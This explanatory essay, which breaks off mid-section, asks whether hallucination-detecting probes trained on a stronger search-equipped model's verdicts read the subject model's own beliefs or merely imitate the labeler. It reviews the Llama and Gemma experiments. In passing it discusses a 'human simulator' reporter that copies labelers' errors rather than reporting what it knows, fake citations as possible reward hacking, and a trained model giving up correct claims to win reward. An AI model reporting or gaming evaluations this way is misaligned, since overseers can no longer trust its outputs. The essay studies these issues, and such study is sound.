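# When a probe learns from a stronger model's verdicts, whose beliefs does it detect?

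## Probes, labels and what it means for a model to believe something

A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate some property of the text the model is processing. Researchers have built probes that recover whether a word is singular or plural, or where the pieces are on an Othello board. They are particularly interested in probes for truth because language models often hallucinate, meaning they state false or unsupported claims as fact, and a probe can run while the model writes, with almost no extra computation.

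Training such a probe takes many labeled claims. Checking the claims in a chatbot's long, detailed answers by hand is slow, so some research groups now give the job to a stronger language model that can search the web. The probe therefore reads the activations of one model, the subject model, but learns from the verdicts of another, the labeler. When the probe flags a claim, it is unclear whether the flag is evidence about the subject model, the labeler, or neither.

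### From a sentence to a score

Suppose a user asks a subject model for a short biography of the mathematician Emmy Noether, and the model writes that she was born in Göttingen. She was born in Erlangen, but she did her most famous work in Göttingen, so the mistake is easy to make.

The model processes this sentence as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, never the reverse, and then transforms the result. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. The activation at "Göttingen" can therefore carry information about Noether, the words "born in" and the city, but not about any words that come after it.

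A linear probe turns that activation, h, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, adds b, and puts the total through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. One can picture w as a direction in the space of activations, and the score as a measure of how far along that direction an activation lies. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula at a layer about 95 percent of the way through the model, with a high score meaning that the token probably belongs to a hallucination. It gives a whole phrase the highest score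 of any token in it, since the error is often in only one part of the phrase, such as "Göttingen" in "born in Göttingen".

The weights come from training. For each claim, let y be 1 if the labeler's verdict was "not supported" and 0 if it was "supported", and let p be the probe's score. In its simplest form, training adjusts w and b to make this quantity small, on average, over all the claims:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

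The probe's training uses only the verdict and the activation. Noether's actual birthplace affects training only through the verdict, and the subject model's own view of her birthplace affects it only through the activation. The best possible p is the probability that the labeler would return "not supported" given this activation, which is a standard result in statistics. In a thin sense, then, every such probe predicts the labeler's verdict. The disagreement is about what information in the activation the prediction relies on, which the formula does not determine.

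A LoRA probe also adds a small set of weights inside the subject model and trains them along with w and b, so the modified model can compute things the original did not.

The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case (here, an unsupported claim) above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives three unsupported claims 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two supported claims 0.5 and 0.1. It ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. When the answer key consists of the labeler's verdicts, a high AUC shows that the probe agrees with the labeler, but not why it agrees.

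### Why the answer matters

A probe that reads the subject model's own state could reveal what the model knows but does not say. Our model might write "Göttingen" while its activations favor Erlangen. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of gap hidden knowledge. Such a probe would be most valuable on questions whose answers nobody can look up, where no labeler can help. A probe that imitates the labeler is still useful because it costs less to run, but it inherits the labeler's blind spots and gives no information about the subject model's own state. A probe that has learned which kinds of sentence tend to be wrong will work until the kinds of sentence change.

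Current practice mixes two descriptions of what a probe does. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use probe scores as a reward to train a model to hallucinate less. They describe probing as a way to read a model's "belief", and they also write that the probe for false claims learns "to imitate the grader's labels". Both descriptions can be true of one probe if the easiest way to imitate the grader is to read the subject model's doubts, but showing that takes evidence.

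### What could count as a belief

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models believe anything, partly because they disagree about what "believe" means. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. The rival, representational view is that a system has a belief only if some structure inside it represents what is believed.

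Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested something like the pragmatic view. They asked models sixteen differently framed questions about each of several hundred cases, such as whether to screen a given patient for kidney disease, and checked whether a single number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict the answers. It predicted them well for highly capable models, so the word "belief" seems to fit, at least for strong models on questions of this type. The result is less useful for locating the belief inside the model, because Smolin and Wilder inferred their number from outputs alone. Smith and colleagues point out that a model might fit the description of a believer without having any internal representation that is easy to access. If a probe failed on such a model, that would not show that the model had no beliefs.

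Anyone who builds a probe needs an account of what the internal representation should be like. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for it: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The more fully a representation meets each standard, the more sense it makes to call it a belief.

Accuracy means that what we decode from the representation is mostly true on claims where we would expect the model to know the answer. The reasoning is that true beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well, and if they don't, there is little point in attributing beliefs to it. The test works only on settled matters such as Noether's birthplace, not open questions such as whether string theory is correct. But many other properties correlate with truth on settled matters. One of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples is being true and easy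 to verify online, which is nearly what a search-equipped labeler marks as supported. This standard alone therefore can't distinguish a probe for the subject model's beliefs from a probe for the labeler's verdicts.

Coherence is how well a probe's scores for related sentences fit together. A probe that gives a low score to "Noether was born in Erlangen" should give a high one to "Noether was not born in Erlangen" and a low one to "Erlangen is Noether's birthplace". Its scores should also be coherent for compounds of simple sentences. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that the accuracy of probes that did well on plain statements fell to around chance once the statements contained "not". *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence in the models' representations and treats coherence as a reference point for measuring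 departures.

Nor would perfect coherence be enough, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved for one well-known method, contrast-consistent search. It trains a probe without any labels, on pairs of texts: a question followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and the same question followed by "No" (x⁻). In this method p is the probability that the text is true, and training minimizes

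[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The left-hand term penalizes a probe whose two probabilities do not add up to one, and the right-hand term penalizes a probe that puts both probabilities near one half. Suppose f is any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions a woman, with value 1 or 0. Let p(x⁺) = f and p(x⁻) = 1 − f. The left-hand term becomes (f − f)², which is zero, and the smaller of f and 1 − f is also zero. A probe can therefore get a perfect score by detecting a property that has nothing to do with truth.

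Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects, so the direction that separates true claims about birthplaces from false ones also separates true claims about chemistry from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for our convenience. A model could track the truth in a different way for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but there would be no single representation for a probe to find.

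The standard of use bears most directly on whose state a probe reads. It requires the subject model to use the representation when it works out what to write. Researchers can test this by pushing the activation along the direction w and checking whether the model now hedges or names another city. A direction that predicts the labeler perfectly but makes no difference to the subject model's output would be a poor candidate for the subject model's belief. Finding an effect is less conclusive, because companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and a model trained this way might well use a representation of what a checker would accept. LoRA probes add a further difficulty, since the added weights may create a representation that the original model never had.

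Even within one model, an expressed belief may be the model's own or that of a character it is simulating. A model asked to write the life of Noether in the voice of a careless biographer may write "Göttingen" because the character would. Smith and colleagues observe that language models' beliefs shift with context far more than those of people or animals, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it to remain hard to distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

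### A stored claim, confidence in it, and a sense of recall

Saying that the model "knows" where Noether was born may mean several things, and a probe could detect one without the others.

Saying that a model believes a claim may mean that the model has the claim stored somewhere. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between storing a fact and being able to access it. Take the fact that Noether came from Erlangen. A model encodes this fact if it can reproduce it in at least one setting close to the text it trained on, such as the encyclopedia passage in which the fact appeared. It knows the fact only if it passes all four questions, two that ask for the city given the person and two that ask for the person given the city. It passes a question if it gets more than half of the gradable answers right. A model might complete the passage about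 Noether with "Erlangen" but fail to answer when someone asks which great algebraist came from there. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, and find it common even in frontier models.

Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge by ranking instead. For a given question, they take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and count the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. If the correct answer, Erlangen, outranks Munich and Berlin but not Göttingen, the share is 2/3. The scores can be external, from the model's output probabilities, or internal, from a probe on its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal scores rank answers better than any external ones by a clear margin. The measure resembles AUC but is computed within a single question. Across thousands of questions, a probe can get a good AUC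 by detecting which questions are hard, but this doesn't help it rank different answers to the same question.

Confidence is a separate matter. A model may be nearly certain that Noether was born in Göttingen, or it may consider Erlangen only slightly more likely than three other towns. Doubt is a useful sign of error, so a probe that detects doubt will often be right about which claims are false. But Gekhman and colleagues warn that success in separating true statements from false ones may come from a representation of uncertainty, without knowledge of the underlying fact. For example, a model can represent "Göttingen" as doubtful without knowing where Noether was born.

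A probe might also detect whether the model has anything to recall about a subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in activation space that mark whether the model recognizes a person or a film as one it can recall facts about. By manipulating these directions, they could make a model refuse questions about familiar entities or invent details about unfamiliar ones. This kind of recognition applies to Noether herself rather than to any claim about her. A probe that detected only recognition would give "born in Erlangen" and "born in Göttingen" much the same score. It could still do well over a large collection of claims, because models make more mistakes about people they barely recognize.

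Here, a model's epistemic state means what it stores about a claim and how strongly it stores it, as distinct from what it says. Recognition is rather indirect evidence of that state.

### Three readings and the cases that separate them

On the subject-state reading, the subject model's activations already encode its stance toward the claim, and the labeler's verdicts only help the probe find that encoding. On the labeler reading, the probe has instead learned to predict the labeler's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

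Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced this contrast in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, and a "reporter" that learns from human answers to questions about what is happening there. The reporter might be a "direct translator", which translates the system's knowledge into human terms, or a "human simulator", which computes what a person watching the camera would think. The two fit the labels equally well if the humans answer every training question correctly, but the simulator fits better if the humans make mistakes, because it copies them.

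*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem and proves that no training strategy whose feedback depends only on an agent's behavior can guarantee an honest agent, even when the feedback is perfect. The result is a warning about linear probes, not a proof, because a probe is far more restricted than the agents in the theorem, and the restriction might favor translation. Another difference is that the labeler usually knows more than the subject model, whereas the humans in the diamond story know less than the system they question. But the probe can predict the labeler's verdicts only from information already in the subject model's activations.

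On the surface reading, the probe has picked up features of the text that correlate with error: an obscure name, a very exact date, a citation to a minor court case. The activations record these features in detail, but they are also in the text, so a classifier without access to the subject model could use them just as well. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes also work on text from other models, and took this as a sign that the probes detect general patterns of hallucination rather than signals specific to one model. This result fits the surface reading but doesn't establish it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the possibility that truth probes track likelihood, meaning how probable a sentence is as a piece of text. Likelihood is hard to place because the subject model computes it, but partly from how ordinary the wording is.

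On most claims, the three readings predict the same score, where a high score means the probe predicts "not supported". Typically, the subject model has learned the fact and states it in an ordinary sentence, and the labeler confirms it, so all three readings predict a low score. A good average result therefore can't show which reading is right. The table lists four cases that can distinguish them.

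| Case | Subject-state reading | Labeler reading | Surface reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject is confidently wrong: it stores Göttingen and writes it, and the labeler rejects it | Low | High | Whatever is usual for a sentence of this kind about a person this famous |
| The subject is unsure but right: it writes Erlangen with little confidence, and the labeler accepts it | Raised if the probe reads confidence, low if it reads the stored claim | Low | As above |
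| The labeler is wrong: the subject firmly stores Erlangen and writes it, and the labeler rejects it | Low | High, if the labeler's mistakes follow a pattern that the probe could learn | High only if the wording resembles that of claims the labeler tends to reject |
| Two models differ: one stores Erlangen and the other Göttingen, and each processes "born in Göttingen" with a probe of its own | High on the model that stores Erlangen, low on the other | High on both | The same on both |

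"Confidently wrong" has to describe the model's internal state. A model with hidden knowledge may write a fluent, unhedged "Göttingen" and still rank Erlangen higher internally. In that case, the subject-state reading also predicts a high score. To use the top row, an experimenter therefore needs an independent way to establish what the model stores.

The entries for the labeler reading describe an ideal imitator, and a real probe will fall short of it. If the subject model's activations contain no information pointing to Erlangen, training the probe on verdicts will not add that information. A low score in the top row is therefore weak evidence against the labeler reading. A high score there is strong evidence against the subject-state reading, provided the model really does store the wrong city. The bottom row also needs some tolerance, because two models will represent the same wording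 somewhat differently and two probes will never agree exactly.

The readings can also be true at the same time. w·h is a sum, and training will put weight on anything in the activation that helps predict the verdict, such as doubt about the city, recognition of the name, and sensitivity to the phrasing. The realistic question for a given probe is how much each contributes to its success.

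## How search-equipped models produce labels for probes

How the labeler reaches its verdicts strongly affects what a probe can learn. Two teams have described this process in detail. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet check answers from Llama and other models, and Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check answers from Gemma-3-12B. Both labelers could search the web, and both teams used the LongFact++ prompt collection.

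### From a prompt to labeled tokens

LongFact++ contains more than 20,000 prompts that call for long answers with many checkable details. Most of them cover 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, with twenty questions on each. The others ask for biographies, research summaries with references, or the facts of landmark court cases. Obeso and colleagues added a request to every prompt for as many names, dates, numbers and places as possible, which pushes the subject model to make specific claims. They left out less famous court cases because models often refused to discuss them, and a refusal contains little to label. The data therefore include few cases in which a model declines to answer because it cannot recall the facts.

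After the subject model answers, Claude receives the prompt and the answer and returns a list of phrases, or spans, with a verdict on each. Claude copies each span word for word, and the software discards any span that does not appear in the answer. Earlier fact-checking systems rewrote an answer as separate claims, which made it hard to tell which tokens of the original were wrong. Half of the spans are at most five tokens long. Longer spans tend to appear when every part of a claim is real but the connection between the parts is false. For example, the National Academy of Sciences exists, but the person may not have been "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946".

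The possible verdicts are "supported", "not supported" and "insufficient information". A detail has to be correct in its context, so "Göttingen" is not supported as Noether's birthplace even though the city exists. Under the instructions, Claude should overlook small technicalities and find things the subject model has "clearly bullshitted". It should also be cautious about very specific or obscure claims, and choose "insufficient information" if it can neither find such a fact nor recall it with confidence.

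Obeso and colleagues then merged "insufficient information" with "not supported" and labeled both as hallucinated. A true but obscure detail, such as the street where Noether grew up, can therefore count as a hallucination if Claude can't confirm it. A probe trained on these labels may learn to assign high scores to obscure details, even ones that the subject model has right. The labels also depend on Claude's own memory as well as what it finds online.

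### Training on phrases

Every token in a hallucinated span gets the label 1, and every other token in the answer gets 0. The simplest approach would be to train the probe on these token labels alone, but then it would have to flag "born" in "born in Göttingen" before the city had appeared. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two terms:

loss = (1 − ω) × Σ over tokens of c·BCE(y, p) + ω × Σ over spans of BCE(y, highest p in the span)

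Training a simple probe minimizes binary cross-entropy (BCE). The constant c is 10 for tokens inside a marked span and 1 for all others, since otherwise the many unmarked tokens would dominate the sum. The number ω rises from 0 to 1 during training.

Suppose the probe gives "born", "in" and "Göttingen" scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The label is 1, so the token-wise loss is about 2.3 for each of the first two words and 0.1 for the city, before multiplying by c. The span loss uses only the highest score, so it is 0.1. If Claude had marked the span as supported, the span loss would be 2.3, and only lowering the highest score would reduce it. The token-wise term gives the probe plenty of feedback early in training. Later, the span term lets the probe give the harmless words low scores as long as it flags the city, which is the word that contains the error.

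For the main results, each Llama probe learned from about 25,000 answers by five different models. Llama-3.3-70B had written only about 9,000 of these, so in most of the training data the subject model processed claims that another model had written. This may favor signals of error that don't depend on which model wrote the text. But probes can perform well without other models' answers. Obeso and colleagues trained probes for three other models on only 2,000 of each model's own answers, and the LoRA versions reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.89 on LongFact, the smaller prompt set that LongFact++ extends.

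LoRA probes also change the model they are attached to. With the light regularization that Obeso and colleagues used in most experiments, the modified Llama-3.1-8B won only 34 percent of comparisons with the original on a test of general answer quality, where 50 percent would mean no change. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9 to 67.4 percent. In some examples, the modified Llama-3.3-70B also became more cautious, adding that it could not confirm a name it had just given. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities restored general performance and lowered the probe's AUC for detecting errors only from 0.894 to 0.890.

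### How well the probes did

The main alternative was semantic entropy, which measures a model's uncertainty using only its outputs. The software cuts the answer off just before a span, has the subject model continue it ten times, and groups the continuations by meaning. If six continuations give Göttingen, three give Erlangen and one gives Munich, the entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1), or about 0.90. If all ten have the same meaning, the entropy is zero.

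The AUCs below are for Llama-3.3-70B. HealthBench consists of medical questions, TriviaQA of trivia questions, and MATH of mathematics problems.

| Test | What decides whether an answer is wrong | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Claude with search | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| HealthBench | Claude with search | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA | Known answers | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
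| MATH | Known answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

On long answers, the ten samples may differ because there are many true things to say, which makes semantic entropy a poor measure of doubt. If the span is "born in Göttingen", for example, the model has to continue from "Emmy Noether was", and "a German mathematician" would be a good continuation. The probes' lead on long answers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they detect something other than doubt.

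The training data included no HealthBench questions, so the result there shows that the probes can handle a new source of questions. But Claude also supplied the HealthBench labels, so a probe that had learned Claude's habits would do well too. TriviaQA and MATH are more informative on this point because another language model compared each answer with a known correct one. The TriviaQA figures are somewhat inflated, since Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the subject model got right all five times or wrong all five times. They also included TriviaQA questions in the training data.

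The MATH result is the most surprising because the probes had seen no mathematics problems in training, and a wrong solution often contains no false name or date. Obeso and colleagues take the result as a sign that the probes detect correctness more broadly. The probes could be detecting the subject model's own doubt, but solution length could also explain the result. A solution's score is the highest score of any token in it, so longer solutions have more chances to score high, and harder problems probably get longer solutions. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy did slightly better on MATH than the linear probe, at 0.852 against 0.845.

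On TriviaQA questions, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of probes trained on TriviaQA. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 AUC behind those trained on long ones, however many training examples they had. Long answers seem to contain most of what a probe needs to learn for short ones, plus something that short answers lack. It is unclear what this is, but it may be the way a model's uncertainty shows up in the middle of a paragraph, or the kinds of detail that Claude rejects. The type of detail alone does not explain the probes' success, because they did about equally well within each common category, such as dates, people and organizations.

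Obeso and colleagues also asked the models directly, by quoting a sentence from the preceding answer and asking whether it contained a hallucination. The models' replies gave AUCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the models on labeled examples helped only slightly. The models' activations thus contain information about Claude's verdicts that their replies don't convey, even after this training, although Obeso and colleagues allow that a better prompt or training set might narrow the gap.

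Even so, the probes are far from reliable. On LongFact, the best probe for Llama-3.3-70B catches 72 percent of hallucinated details at a threshold that wrongly flags 10 percent of supported ones. In another test, Obeso and colleagues stopped the model and had it decline to answer whenever a probe score passed 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 28 to 50 percent, but the share of questions it answered fell from 76 to 19 percent. Its correct answers therefore fell from about 21 to about 10 per hundred questions.

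### How often Claude was right

A person who had not seen Claude's verdicts checked 50 randomly chosen spans with a search engine and agreed with Claude on 84 percent of them. With so few spans, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 71 to 92 percent. The check also didn't measure how many errors Claude failed to mark at all.

To measure those, Obeso and colleagues had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages as conversational answers and then plant errors in them, such as a wrong date or a misattributed quotation. Claude caught 729 of the 904 planted errors, or 80.6 percent. It also wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the details it extracted from unchanged passages. Obeso and colleagues warn that real answers are probably harder to check than text adapted from Wikipedia.

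Claude missed the other 175 errors because it never picked them out for checking. Whenever it marked a span that overlapped a planted error, it gave the right verdict. In training, the tokens of a missed error are labeled 0, like ordinary text. They have a tenth of the weight of tokens in a marked span, which limits the harm. False alarms get full weight, and the damage they do depends on whether they follow a pattern that a probe could learn.

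As a further check, Obeso and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, label 224 of the test answers. Although the probes had learned from Sonnet's verdicts, they agreed slightly better with Opus's. The AUC was 0.923 with Opus's labels and 0.910 with Sonnet's for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.941 and 0.933 for Llama-3.3-70B. If the probes had mainly learned Sonnet's quirks, one would expect them to agree better with Sonnet. But the two labelers come from the same company and search the same web, so this test can't rule out that the probes learned mistakes that both labelers make.

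### Gemini's verdicts on Gemma

On a larger scale, Prasad and colleagues collected about 77,000 answers from Gemma and had Gemini label nearly five million claims in them. Gemini first listed the checkable claims without using search, then checked them with search in batches of ten. It checked every claim twice, and if the two verdicts differed, the claim was labeled "insufficient information". This removes many careless mistakes, but not those that Gemini makes both times.

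Of the claims, 65 percent were supported, 23 percent were not supported and 12 percent had insufficient information. Only "not supported" counts as a hallucination here, so an obscure detail that nobody can confirm could be counted as a hallucination in the Claude data but not in the Gemini data. The labelers, subject models and probes also differ, so AUCs from the two projects are not directly comparable.

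The system uses four probes. Suppose Gemma writes that Noether was born in Göttingen. A localization probe marks where the claim begins and ends, and a classification probe estimates the probability that it is unsupported. If the estimate is at least 0.7, the system prompts Gemma, in a separate conversation, to maintain, correct or retract the claim. A correction probe or a retraction probe then scores what Gemma writes. These scores are the rewards during training, so Gemma learns to write corrections and retractions that the probes rate highly.

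All four probes are more complex than a linear probe. The localization probe is a small four-layer transformer, the type of network that language models use. The others are attention probes, which compute a weight for each token, take the weighted sum of transformed activations, and apply a linear layer to the result. The classification probe does this sixteen times in parallel, at two layers near the middle of Gemma, and processes the whole claim at once. Prasad and colleagues rightly consider these probes very limited compared with the language models that usually serve as reward models. But the probes can combine information from several words in ways that a linear probe can't, so their success is slightly weaker evidence than a linear probe's would be that Gemma had already computed what they detect.

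On held-out answers, the classification probe reached an AUC of 0.94. Its task was harder in actual use because it relied on the localization probe's claim boundaries and because Gemma had changed during training. About 85 percent of its flags were correct (precision), and it caught 56 percent of the hallucinations (recall). When the system left the corrections out of the text, precision was 88 percent and recall was 61 percent. If the probe flagged something that Gemini had not listed as unsupported, Gemini checked it again and could still count the flag as correct.

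The probes are meant to save money. Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 steps of training with Gemini as the judge would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees, at $35 per thousand requests. Scoring the same steps with probes cost about $3,818 in computing time, roughly 90 times less. The comparison covers only scoring corrections and retractions during training, and leaves out the cost of the original labels needed to train the probes.

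### What Gemma could say for itself

The labeled data also indicate how often Gemma knew the right answer. Prasad and colleagues told Gemma that a grader had flagged a claim in a student's answer, and asked what to do about it. Gemma stood by 39 percent of the 1.14 million unsupported claims, tried to correct 48 percent and retracted 13 percent. Only 15 percent of the corrections that Gemini graded succeeded, so Gemma produced a good replacement for roughly 7 percent of all its unsupported claims. This may understate what Gemma knew, because it had only one attempt at each claim and a model can fail to retrieve something it knows. Still, the figure suggests that a probe on Gemma usually detects something less than knowledge of the correct answer, possibly only doubt about the claim.

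Before training, Gemma fixed about 6 percent of the errors that the probes caught. After training, with the probes choosing among 32 attempts, it fixed about 22 percent and properly retracted another 36 percent. The rewards were scores and contained no correct answers, so some of the facts in the corrections were probably in the model from the start. But a correction didn't always require such facts to count as fixing the claim. In one case, Gemma had cited an invented study on cancer cells, and Gemini accepted the correction that numerous studies had explored the link, which a model can write without information about any of them.

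Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with Gemma's own written judgments. They had the untrained Gemma write 256 corrections or retractions for each flagged claim, then picked one either by probe score or by asking Gemma to rate each attempt from 1 to 10. A single attempt resolved about 17 percent of the errors. Picking by Gemma's ratings raised this to 22 percent, and picking by probe score to 34 percent. The gap between the two methods is nearly 13 points in their full results but nearly 15 in their main text. They conclude that Gemma's activations contain a good ranking of the attempts that Gemma cannot express when asked.

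The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because Gemma had only a prompt, while the correction probe was trained on 489,260 of Gemini's grades and the retraction probe on another 138,498. Part of the probes' advantage may therefore come from learning Gemini's standards. The Llama experiment reduces this worry a little, since training improved the Llama models' written judgments only slightly. Neither result settles whether the extra information in the activations is knowledge the model can't express or cues about what the labeler will accept.

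In a separate account for Goodfire, the interpretability company where they work, Prasad and colleagues consider why a model might write a claim that it "knows" is doubtful. The model may be uncertain whether the task calls for facts, since people also ask language models for fiction. Its earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. Or the part of the network that checks facts may have little influence on the part that writes. These explanations assume that the probe detects knowledge Gemma already has.

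### What the 58 percent measures

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent. Gemini rejected an average of 17.5 claims per answer from the original Gemma and 15.8 from the trained Gemma, a reduction of 10 percent. When the system inserted the corrections and retractions into the text as Gemma wrote, the number fell to 9.6, which accounts for another 35 percentage points. Of those 9.6, Gemma fixed or retracted about 3.1, but it also spoiled about 0.9 correct claims that the probes had flagged by mistake. That left 7.4, which accounts for the remaining 13 points.

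The largest part of the improvement thus comes from putting corrections into the text. Each correction prevents later claims from building on the error, and it may also make Gemma more careful. Much of this effect occurs without training. Prasad and colleagues got an in-context reduction of about 25 percent by inserting the original Gemma's corrections at the places selected by the probes. The improvement also did not come simply from the trained model saying less. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer without inserted corrections and 59.1 with them, compared with 63.6 before training.

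When the probes wrongly flagged a correct claim, the original Gemma maintained it between 29 and 44 percent of the time, depending on the run. The trained Gemma almost never did, because maintaining a claim always earned zero reward. So in the finished system, the probe determines which claims are treated as suspect, and Gemma no longer uses its own judgment to overrule it.

All these numbers are harder to interpret because Gemini labeled the claims that trained the probes, graded the corrections that trained the reward probes, and counted the hallucinations that remained at the end. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most labels are therefore "internally consistent by construction". Strictly speaking, the system reduced the number of claims that Gemini rejects by 58 percent. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the probes may learn not to flag it, Gemma may learn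 to write it, and the final count won't include it.

As a safeguard, Prasad and colleagues manually audited more than 500 random examples, repeating the web searches and checking whether the verdict fitted the context. They deliberately looked at hard cases, such as ambiguous claims and citations. But they report no agreement rate to compare with the 84 percent for Claude, and no estimate of how many of Gemini's verdicts are wrong.

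### Other sources of labels, and what the teams think they are reading

Several projects from 2026 vary this method. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reuses the search-based labels for the two Llama models to judge whole answers, counting an answer as hallucinated if at least 10 percent of its marked spans are "not supported". In a typical answer with 13 spans, two unsupported spans are enough. Any mistakes in the original verdicts carry over to work that reuses them. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) produces labels without web search by combining text matching, similarity of meaning and a language model's verdict.

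A narrower question, such as whether a citation is real, may give cleaner results. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Tülu-3-8B as it wrote 2,363 fabricated and 2,224 real citations. On the hardest held-out questions, the probe reached an AUC of 0.895, while a probe for question difficulty reached 0.530. A general truthfulness probe scored 0.434 on the citations, slightly worse than guessing, so "truth" in one set of labels may not be the same target as "truth" in another.

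The two main teams give quite different descriptions of what their probes detect. Obeso and colleagues write of "model-agnostic features of factuality". Prasad and colleagues write of reading the model's "belief", by which they mean its uncertainty about a claim. They stress that the probes are well calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of claims scored 0.8 are unsupported. But Gemini labels the claims as supported or unsupported, so a probe that relied only on a sentence's style could be calibrated in the same way. The two descriptions are compatible if language models tend to be uncertain about the same claims, which is plausible given how much training text they share.

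## The case that the probe reads the subject model's own knowledge

On the subject-state reading, the stronger model's verdicts only help training find a signal that the subject model already computes. An engineer can calibrate a cheap thermometer against an expensive one, and the cheap one then measures the temperature of whatever room it is in. Proponents think that a probe trained on a stronger model's verdicts likewise measures the subject model.

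### How much a small probe can know

The main argument for this view is that a linear probe is too small to contain much knowledge of its own. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, compared with about eight billion in the model. It has no room for a table of birthplaces, and verdicts on other mathematicians would not reveal Noether's. Suppose no training answer mentioned Noether, yet the probe gives "born in Erlangen" a low score and "born in Göttingen" a high one. The difference has to come from the activations, and so from what Llama learned before anyone trained a probe.

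*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) uses linear probes for a related reason. A linear probe succeeds only if the activations already separate the two classes, whereas a more complex classifier could score well by learning a boundary that matches no single direction in the activations. Extra capacity also seems to add little in practice, since the LoRA probes that Obeso and colleagues trained for Llama-3.3-70B did only slightly better than the linear ones.

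Gekhman and colleagues tested a case much like the Noether example. They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They ranked the answers with a linear probe trained on about 2,000 other questions. For every model and every type of question, the probe ranked answers better than any score based on the model's output probabilities, by 40 percent on average. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. When the researchers asked Llama whether each answer was correct, the probability it gave to "True" ranked the answers almost as well as the probe did. In about 7 percent of questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one once the researchers added it to the list.

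Because each ranking compares answers to a single question, this is good evidence that activations can contain knowledge that a model's answers don't show. The practical gain was smaller, with average accuracy rising from 21.2 percent for the model's ordinary answer to 23.7 percent when the probe chose among the sampled answers. It would have been 32.0 percent if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

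A small probe can't supply the facts itself, but it may not be using the facts in the activations either. With 4,097 adjustable numbers, it can instead learn that exact dates and obscure names go with errors. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by pairing a correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question, so that features of the question couldn't help the probe tell them apart. They also trained mostly on questions the model could answer, so the model probably had the information the probe was supposed to find.

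A probe trained on search-based verdicts lacks this protection because many of its training claims concern facts that the subject model never learned. The model's activations don't contain the right verdicts on those claims, so training can reduce the loss only by using other signals, such as the model's doubt or the claim's wording. The view that labels only point the probe to knowledge the model already has is therefore much safer for some training sets than for others.

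### From asking models to reading their activations

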